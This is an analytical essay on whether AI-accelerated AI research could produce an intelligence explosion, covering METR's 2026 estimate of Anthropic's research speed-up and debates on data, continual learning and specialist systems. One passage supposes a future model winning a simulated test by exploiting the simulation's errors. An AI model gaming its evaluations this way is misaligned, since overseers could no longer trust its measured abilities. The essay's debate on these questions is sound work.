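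Weak recursion doesn't require the technology to have general intelligence. Iron has no intelligence at all, and the smiths supplied the general intelligence. An AI specialized in AI research could take part in weak recursion just as easily, and with far more effect. Strong recursion requires much more, because the system would have to set its own goals, judge the results and obtain whatever its successor needed. A specialized system could do this only if chips, data and electricity were already in place and its goal was something it understood, such as building a better specialized system.

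"Weak" refers to AI's role in the research, not to the speed of progress. Ball thinks weak recursion could raise AI capabilities faster over the next year or so than at any time so far. The category also covers a wide range of cases. If AI did 99% of a company's research and a committee approved each training run, that would still be weak recursion, but the company might progress far faster than one whose AI only wrote code.

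### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of AI's effect on its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

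METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose before and after October 2025. The table shows how many times faster the scores rose afterwards.

| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
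| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main estimate implies about two years' worth of earlier progress in one year. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's comparison, in which the past year's benchmark gain equals the gain from October 2023 to October 2025.

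The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

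Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the technical documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR arrived at a higher figure because it had data on newer, unreleased models. Those models also make it more plausible that the rise reflects a lasting change in the trend and not a single jump.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. With the earlier pace set at 1 and the present pace at 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase and everything else 0.2. Without the additional help from AI, the pace would be 1.2, so this help makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain and thinks that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause.

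AI contributes mostly by assisting researchers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life". This is an example of the mixed case, in which people choose among ideas and AI makes each idea faster to try.

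Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that the missing material includes estimates of acceleration in training, a breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but the breakdown is the evidence readers would most need to tell whether progress came from a better research process or a bigger budget.

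### What "well-specified tasks" leaves out

METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade, such as speeding up a program without changing its output. Deciding whether that program is worth speeding up, or noticing that an experiment tests the wrong thing, is a different kind of work. Newsroom America reported that models did badly at this kind of work in METR's judgement tasks.

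Ball suspects that human researchers usually do the specifying, guided by objectives their managers and executives set. He therefore sees ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic but almost none of strong recursion. He has a stake in the question, because his employer competes with Anthropic and is automating its own research, but his view fits METR's finding that AI mostly assists.

If an index consists of well-specified tasks, models' scores on it can rise twice as fast without the models getting any better at specifying tasks. The gain still helps research. If one instruction from a researcher used to produce an afternoon of reliable work and now produces a week of it, she can make the same progress with fewer instructions. Further gains would stop speeding her up once she spent all her time deciding what to ask for.

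There is also some evidence that AI systems need less precise instructions than they used to, at least in programming. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Nobody outside the company has audited the figure, and in a coding task people have usually already decided that the program should exist.

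METR lists reasons the estimate could be too high or too low. The index might overstate real improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look larger. But further automation of research could already be raising the pace above the estimate.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, using its own models to make the ratings. That figure measures a share of the work, not a gain in speed. Even if that 26% took no time and AI did nothing else, the partial-automation formula would allow a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Most of the gain needed to double the speed would have to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

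Other figures from Anthropic are much larger. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Anthropic also counted eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

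These numbers are compatible with a doubling of progress. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may all fail. When labour is easy to get, people also take on tasks they would not have bothered with before, so much of the additional output is worth less than the work they used to do.

A company's public figures can also be too low. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements (Benzinga, 2026). But Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section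 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. Shortly before METR's study appeared, the company disclosed in its IPO documents that AI might very soon speed up progress enough to meet the company's own definition of dramatic acceleration. McCandlish then promised that Anthropic would report its own analysis in the following weeks, according to ETV Bharat.

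OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. When people and AI share the work, this figure is more useful than the length of the tasks because it shows how often the system's weaknesses take up people's time.

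### Is the loop strong enough?

AI can speed up research without creating a feedback loop that sustains itself. Naam (2026), who compared benchmark results with companies' own task data, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that today's feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger for progress to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects very rapid progress, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

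Cunningham and colleagues based their milder estimate, that the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be, on a fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points of the index. In their model, a loop five to ten times too weak, as Naam estimates, would correspond to a gain of only about 1.3 to 1.6 times over those points. METR's numbers imply that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, much nearer to Naam's range than to fourfold.

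That comparison is rough because METR looked at a different period and pace differs from productivity. If ideas are getting harder to find, researchers must become more productive just to maintain the old pace, so their real productivity gain is probably larger than 1.7. An average also wouldn't reveal whether the loop has strengthened recently. But the comparison shows that progress can double even when the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

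METR's result surprised people on the other side of the debate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation from the report suggests full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He also cites Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, who extended Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Such extrapolations assume that the remaining work resembles what AI has already taken over, and the trend will slow if AI first took the quarter that was easiest to specify.

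Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI progress already looks different in real work. On his adjusted reading of OpenAI's November data, the length of real research tasks that its models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He also thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with competitors, which would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers' models.

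Differences in expertise could explain part of the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps that Naam found between METR's chart and real tasks at OpenAI and Google. METR times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and experts in the particular field, such as a company's own staff, might be up to ten times as fast. In the extreme case, this would account for a factor of ten and leave a three- to fourfold gap, which is about two doublings, or eight months at a doubling every four months. Naam's evidence on growth is more damaging to the forecasts than the gap is, because a slower rate on real tasks would keep widening the gap. However, five months is a short period for measuring a rate, particularly when the company changed its method between reports.

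A short horizon also matters less in the mixed case than in strong recursion. An agent that fails one task in five can't work unsupervised for a month, but it may still save a lot of time if someone can quickly spot its failures.

### Spending on compute

Ball mentions critics who offer another explanation for Anthropic's progress, which is that the company's spending on compute is growing even faster than its capabilities. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much of it came from AI.

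METR says it is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. But this claim does not cover compute for experiments or for inference, which means running trained models. Ball objects that AI now uses inference compute to do software engineering, experiment design, data generation and analysis, and that every leading company has increased its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period. He sees this as exactly what weak recursion looks like, limited by the capital the company can raise.

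Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a similar objection about experiments and puts numbers on it. He borrows a model from Greenblatt in which

software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

This has the same form as Whitfill and Wu's production function with σ equal to 1. Suppose AI doubles the amount of research labour. This alone multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46. More ideas are only useful if the company can test them, so Tadepalli argues that it has a strong incentive to double its research compute as well. The extra compute multiplies the pace by another 2^0.45, or 1.37, which brings the total increase to a factor of two. On this division, AI accounts for 55% of the combined effect. 55% of METR's 80% is 44% of the acceleration, so Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

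The same formula can be used to check the staff polls. If people really did 12 times as much research labour, progress would be 3.9 times as fast even without more compute. That is faster than the highest rate METR would have found unsurprising, so either the polls overstate the increase in labour or labour contributes less to progress than the model assumes.

Tadepalli's division depends on how much research compute Anthropic actually added, and the public version of METR's report does not give the breakdown. When Anthropic uses chips for experiments, it can't use them to serve customers. If moving chips to research became more and more costly, Anthropic may have added less than the model's recommended amount, and AI's own share would then be larger.

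If Anthropic bought more compute for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could credit AI with the effects of both the higher productivity and the extra compute. That seems fair to me when explaining the past year, but it is misleading when predicting an explosion, because the loop can only continue this way while the company keeps finding more chips and the money to pay for them. METR saw no evidence of a shortage of experiment compute that would stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident, since its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

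### Where the generality is

Even on METR's central estimate, Anthropic made two years of progress in one. An explosion would have to be much faster. Three years of progress in six months, for example, would be a sixfold acceleration. The evidence of acceleration so far is good but incomplete, and it comes from an organisation whose staff can set goals, negotiate for chips and tell whether a result matters.

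The AI evidently did not need to be fully general to speed things up. Models that could not design an evaluation METR wanted to use still helped bring about something close to a doubling, because people supplied the judgement. The implications for a true specialist are less clear, because Claude's broad knowledge may help it in ways people don't notice, such as when it interprets a vague request or recognizes that a test set is out of date. A company could test this by giving one team a general model and another team a model with equal technical skill but narrow knowledge, then comparing how far each team got and how often its members had to step in.

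People might be able to keep making some of the decisions even as progress accelerated. Suppose each new version of the AI worked twice as fast as the last and needed half as many human decisions per project. The research director's workload would stay the same while the pace doubled with each version. A narrow system could then drive an intelligence explosion, with a fixed number of people supplying the generality it lacked. This would work only if the need for their judgement on each project kept falling as fast as the AI sped up, which would be hardest for a specialized system to achieve with decisions that depend on what the model is for.

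## Could a specialist researcher build a generally intelligent system?

A specialist researcher that knows no law or medicine might still build a system that is good at both. AlphaZero's programmers built a system that plays Go better than they do, and evolution, an unintelligent process, produced human intelligence.

The specialist needs a way to tell whether its product has improved. The rules of Go determine who won each game, and evolution's test was whether an organism survived and had offspring. Suppose a designer tries 1,000 random changes and only one of them helps. A perfect test picks out that one. A test that also passes 5% of the useless changes lets through about 50 of them, so the designer ends up with about 51 changes and can't tell which one works. The designer needs a better test to raise the share of good changes among those that pass, because trying a million changes instead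 would leave that share the same.

An AI system would count as generally intelligent if it were expert in many fields at release, or if it started out ignorant but could learn each field quickly on the job. To build the first kind, the specialist needs a test in each field, such as law or medicine. To build the second, it may only need to measure how quickly the system learns, which it can do on any subject with checkable answers.

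### Breadth as one more research problem

The forecasters behind AI 2027 expect systems far better than the best people at every cognitive task within about a year of AI taking over all coding. In their reasoning, breadth is one more research problem. They estimate how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divide by the factor by which AI has sped up research. If people would need 50 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a system that is superhuman at everything, and AI makes research 100 times as fast, the step takes six months. (These numbers are invented.)

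The division is right only if AI can speed up all 50 years of the work. If one of those years is spent gathering experience that nobody can speed up, the step takes about a year and a half, and if ten of them are, it takes more than ten years. The scenario's fictional AI company also pays people to record themselves doing long tasks, so the scenario does not rely on algorithms alone. But the forecast depends heavily on how much of the remaining work can't be sped up.

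Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to superintelligence, by which they roughly mean a system more capable than a large organization of people. Developers could scale up existing systems, find a new kind of AI, combine many agents into a collective, or use AI to recursively improve AI, and they could pursue these routes in parallel. A specialist in AI research could search for new kinds of AI and help improve AI recursively. But scaling up the specialist might only produce a better specialist, and a collective of its copies would lack the same abilities that it lacks.

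All four routes start from a system that already has roughly human-level general intelligence, so they are little help in working out how a narrow system could get there. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by training agents on the results of the agents' own actions. Some of those actions take place in the real world rather than in simulations, though, and a specialist can't act in the real world unless somebody gives it access. Genewein and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out continued acceleration, but that even a superintelligence might not be able to do everything people imagine, such as curing ageing.

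### Does each skill need its own practice?

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that this would quickly lead to superintelligence in every field. He expects that only after companies have put AI to work throughout the economy. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He thinks an AI system that improved itself against benchmarks inside a data centre would only appear to approach superintelligence.

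Reed starts from the premise that AI systems get good at what they practise. Models can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam, but they are not close to being able to practise law, and they still lose at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for reinforcement learning, where one engineer spends a week building an environment to fix a single observed failure. He thinks developers would not need to work through failures one at a time if general ability came from a common source.

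One objection is that practice in one field often helps in others. For example, training on mathematics improved a model's programming. Reed replies that if reinforcement learning generalized widely, AI companies would have shown it by now. I think he is partly right, because the measured transfer is real but uneven.

Another objection is that Reed's premise could be true without slowing a specialist down much. Building a practice environment is software work, which a specialist does best, and a million copies working at an engineer's pace could build a million environments in a week. But somebody has to notice a model's failures before building environments to correct them. An engineer can see that a model's code is wrong because she knows what good code does, but a specialist that has never seen a sound merger agreement would not know which clauses a model had got wrong.

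### Records of people at work

Reed's next premise is that AI companies lack the data to practise most things. Programmers leave their work on the internet, but for most other jobs the internet holds descriptions, commentary and advice. Reed compares training on this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He finds, for example, that Anthropic's Claude writes persuasive advice about the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

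He also asks how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed. He guesses that the same progress would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most jobs today lack a comparable source of data. He admits that the premise is partly a guess.

The best reply, from Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), is that people could collect the missing data. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience per occupation. Covering 1,000 occupations would take a million people and, at $20,000 each, cost $20 billion, a large but not impossible sum for the biggest technology companies.

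Reed anticipates something like this, imagining an AI company that builds its own factories and pays workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He still counts this as involvement in the real economy, and he expects it to be slow and expensive. He and Forethought agree that a system needs data from outside the data centre before it can do most jobs, but they disagree about how long collecting it would take.

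Much depends on whether the owners of the data will share it. Many businesses see their data as their main advantage over competitors, and AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on it. Forethought expects exclusive deals, in which a model trained on one firm's data works only for that firm. Once one firm in a competitive industry has such a model, the others will find it hard to refuse similar deals. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion. That guess doesn't cover hospitals, courts or government offices, where competition is weaker and the law often restricts who may see the records.

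### Learning more from less

AI systems could also get around the shortage by learning more from each example, which researchers call sample efficiency. Reed's third premise is that this can't replace data that doesn't exist. If a company has no examples, a system will learn nothing from them, however sample-efficient it is. He also doubts that algorithms have become much more sample-efficient, because much of the measured progress seems to have come from better data. Forethought concedes that this is quite plausible.

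Models could certainly learn more efficiently from data. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens receives about 500,000 times as much as a person.

Making models bigger would not close the gap. The essay uses an equation from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study, in which a model's prediction error is

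E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides compute between N and D in the best way, the term with N is about 0.82 times the term with D. With infinitely many weights, the term with N disappears, so the term with D can grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the error. D can then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28), or about 8.5. That is tiny compared with 500,000, so learning as efficiently as people do would take a different kind of algorithm.

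Finding a general learning algorithm is a machine-learning problem, so a specialist might solve it. Forethought argues that people underestimate how useful such an algorithm would be because they confuse a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm to train networks that mastered each game. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, began as a tool for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, but people now use it to study string theory.

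A specialist could therefore develop a learning algorithm on code and mathematics, then test it on very different computer tasks, such as playing a video game, using specialized accounting software and navigating a badly designed government IT system. If the algorithm worked on all of them, it would probably work in a law office too. It wouldn't need records of legal work beforehand, because it would learn on the job from about as many examples as a trainee does. This is a good answer to Reed's point about data that doesn't exist, because as long as somebody gives the system the work, it can create the data by doing it.

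### Systems that go on learning after release

Reed considers this possibility in terms of continual learning, in which a system keeps acquiring skills while it is in use. Automated researchers might design a perfect continual learner inside a data centre, and it could become an expert at anything within moments of leaving. Reed argues that the researchers couldn't tell which of two learning algorithms was better without testing them on a diverse set of real problems, which evolution had and a data centre lacks.

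The examples on the other side are weaker than they look. Chess and Go both have fixed rules, a clear winner and no hidden information, so AlphaZero's success at both is little evidence that its method would work in a negotiation. The transformer spread to very different kinds of data, but engineers had to supply the data and the scoring each time. Human learning is the best example, because it evolved on the savannah and can still handle string theory. But life on the savannah involved incomplete information, people who deceived each other and consequences that arrived months later, and a set of computer tasks might lack all of these.

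Reed's answer therefore seems strong if the specialist sees only code and proofs, but much weaker if its owner can arrange a few real tests. Forethought points out that AI companies have some real tasks to check their algorithms on. A dozen trial placements in ordinary offices might show that one algorithm learns faster than another, long before the company releases anything across the whole economy.

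The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), raises a different doubt in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He finds it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn will find the algorithm for human-like learning, which people have sought for most of a century. But a researcher can build a system with abilities it lacks itself, so his doubt is better read as one about research skill. A researcher that learns slowly from its own experiments would need to run more of them.

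Forethought describes a version of this problem that would be especially serious for a specialist. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of human-written explanations and programs. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, so the models may understand it poorly. They could write the explanations themselves, but models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion without stopping it, and would be surprised if all such data problems together more than doubled the time it took.

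### What simulation can and cannot supply

Reed's remaining premise is that simulated practice won't fill the gap, partly because its results can be misleading. Suppose Claude 8 is testing whether a new algorithm has made Claude 9 better at becoming president of the United States. It can only look at the results of a simulated campaign, which Claude 9 could win by exploiting whatever the simulation gets wrong.

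Even an excellent test would not remove the need to try the system on real tasks. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that training never fully achieves the objective that developers specify, however well they specify it, because the model's form, the limited data and the search for good weights all introduce errors. These errors may be small, but the only way to find out how small they are on a real task is to try the system on that task.

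Reed's other reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises. Customers reveal what they want only when they choose, so the relevant information does not exist before a product goes on sale, and even a perfect simulator could not produce it. Reed compares this to the board game Twilight Imperium. He prepares for weeks for a game that lasts about 12 hours, and his opponents make his plans worthless within five minutes. He expects much the same to happen to the plans of a superintelligence that has just left the data centre.

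Reed's argument applies to running a restaurant or winning an election, where success depends on choices that people have yet to make. It matters little for judging whether a bridge will stand or a scan shows a tumour. People also learn to predict each other from limited experience, since somebody who has run one restaurant knows a lot about running the next. So Reed has given a good reason to think that some skills require contact with customers or voters, but not that general intelligence as a whole does. He is also arguing against *superintelligence* in every field, whereas a system that did most jobs as well as an ordinary competent person would be generally intelligent and would need to learn much less.

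### Intelligence that grows through work

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) expects AI to become general by learning on the job. He describes a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of a model do different jobs, learn from them as people do, and then combine what they have learned. A million copies that each worked for a month would together gain more than 80,000 years of experience. Such a system might become a superintelligence without any further improvement in its algorithms.

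The returns to adding copies would probably diminish. Patel suggests that the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a lot, and the next 1,000 less. If useful knowledge grew with the square root of the number of copies, for instance, 100 times as many copies would learn only ten times as much. More copies also can't shorten the wait when it takes a year to find out whether a consultant's advice was good.

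In this picture, a specialist could supply the learning algorithm, but the breadth would come from employers. Nobody knows when such an algorithm will arrive. In December 2025, Patel thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. Researchers at Anthropic are more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei sees evidence that the problem is easier than it seems, and that Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

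Continual learning would also make it a disadvantage to keep a system inside a data centre. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* gives the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic used internally from February 2026 but did not release until June. If models learned mainly from use, a delay like that would give competitors a four-month lead in experience. A company that wanted a general system would have a strong reason to release it early, while one that only wanted faster AI research could keep its system private.

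Chollet argued in 2017 that an intelligence explosion is impossible because intelligence depends on its surroundings. His summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, is that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and that the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does. On this view, most of what people can do is stored in their civilization, so a cleverer brain in the same surroundings would achieve much less than its designer hoped.

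The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that human abilities would look almost supernatural to a chimpanzee, and that the civilization of 2017 would have looked like magic in 1517. The chimpanzee is a good counterexample, since no chimpanzee raised among people has learned law. But the comparison with 1517 seems to me to favour Chollet, because human brains hardly changed in those 500 years while civilization changed enormously. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to Chollet's use of the "no free lunch" theorem, which Aaronson considers trivial.

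Chollet's argument holds up only in its claim that a system needs rich surroundings to become broadly capable. That doesn't rule out an explosion in AI research, because the surroundings for that work are mostly code, data and chips, which the specialist system already has.

### Training a diagnostic system without knowing medicine

To see where these limits apply, suppose a specialist that knows no medicine tries to build a system that detects a type of cancer on scans.

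| Step | What the specialist can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to detect | Very little | Doctors who know which diagnoses change the treatment |
| Get the scans | Write software to sort and clean them | Hospitals that hold the scans and have permission to share them |
| Label the scans | Find labels that contradict each other | Doctors' opinions, tissue samples or later medical records |
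| Design and train the network | All of it | Nothing |
| Test it on unused scans | All of it, once the labels exist | Nothing more |
| Decide when to raise an alarm | The arithmetic | Somebody to weigh a missed cancer against a needless biopsy |
| Try it in other hospitals | Analyse the results | New patients, staff and scanners |
| Find out whether patients live longer | Analyse the results | Patients and, often, years |

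The labels limit how good the system can get. If doctors mislabel 10% of the scans, a system that reproduces their mistakes scores 100% and a perfect one scores only 90%. To build something better than the doctors, the specialist needs tissue samples or records of what happened to the patients later. Hospitals already have such records for past patients, so the specialist doesn't always have to wait for results. But a new treatment has no past patients, so measuring five-year survival takes five years.

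A system that screens scans for cancer can't learn from the scans alone how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to order a needless biopsy. If missing a cancer is 19 times as bad, the system should raise an alarm whenever the probability of cancer is above 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. A specialist system can calculate this threshold instantly, but patients and doctors have to supply the ratio.

Results also vary between hospitals. Suppose the system detects 90% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. In a clinic where 10% of patients have the cancer, two thirds of its alarms are correct. In a screening programme where 1% have it, only about 15% are. A specialist AI researcher could do this calculation, but it could not learn that the two groups of patients differed unless somebody told it or it received data from both.

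So the specialist's ignorance of medicine is a smaller obstacle than its lack of access to doctors and patients. With that access, it could probably build a very good detector. But medicine involves thousands of small judgements like this one. Patel describes a dinner where a biologist said part of her job was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel argues that nobody wants to build a training process for every such task in every laboratory, since laboratories prepare their slides differently.

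A specialist would make the training nearly free, which weakens his point, but the biologist would still have to label the examples. If the model needed 500 labelled dots at ten seconds each, she would spend almost an hour and a half labelling, and she would have to do it again if the slides were prepared differently. A fast learner would need only a few examples and a sentence of explanation, as a new assistant does. For work made up of many small tasks, the specialist would therefore do better to build one good learner than thousands of detectors. The learner would still need experience with patients before anyone could trust it with their care.

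### An explosion confined to a few fields

AI could improve extremely fast in software, mathematics and computer security while lagging in most other work. This outcome would fall between superintelligence in every field and mere skill at passing benchmarks. Much of the work in these three fields can be checked inside the data centre. For example, software can check each step of a proof, and a test machine can show whether an attack succeeded.

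Forethought expects something like this during a software intelligence explosion. Companies would train their systems on AI research and closely related fields such as mathematics, security and software engineering, along with some general skills like computer use. The systems' ability at less related work might improve much more slowly. Forethought thinks this phase would end once AI companies start collecting data from other industries, but if Reed is right, it could last much longer.

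Recent results suggest that a specialist might be enough, since they did not require AI that could run a company or treat a patient. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. Other systems produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with machine-checked proofs, or helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

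They would also spread without further gains in ability. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a search for security flaws that costs $1 million today would cost about $16,000 in three years, which many more attackers and defenders could afford.

Defenders may not be able to keep up, because repairs take effect only once somebody installs them. The average number of known flaws still open to attack equals the rate of discovery multiplied by the time each repair takes to install. If that takes four weeks, ten discoveries a week leave 40 flaws open at any time, and 1,000 a week leave 4,000. A hospital that has to test each update before installing it on medical equipment can't easily work a hundred times faster, even if AI writes the repairs instantly. An AI system that knows no medicine could then do serious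 harm to a hospital by shutting down its computers.

For this reason I disagree with one of Reed's conclusions. He suggests that policymakers may be wrong to focus on automated AI research and on how companies use AI internally, since superintelligence in every field will require wide use. Even if he is right about that, a private intelligence explosion in computer security could be dangerous long before the system could manage a business, and outsiders might have little warning.

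Most of daily life would change more slowly. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes better models from an economy that improves itself, which would require removing people from both physical and digital work. After a year of an intelligence explosion confined to AI research, builders would still have to wait for concrete to set, and courts would still have to wait for witnesses. But the company that owned the specialist system might have a far better learning algorithm and enough money to pay for trials in law firms and clinics. How soon its products became general would then depend largely on how quickly those workplaces gave them access.
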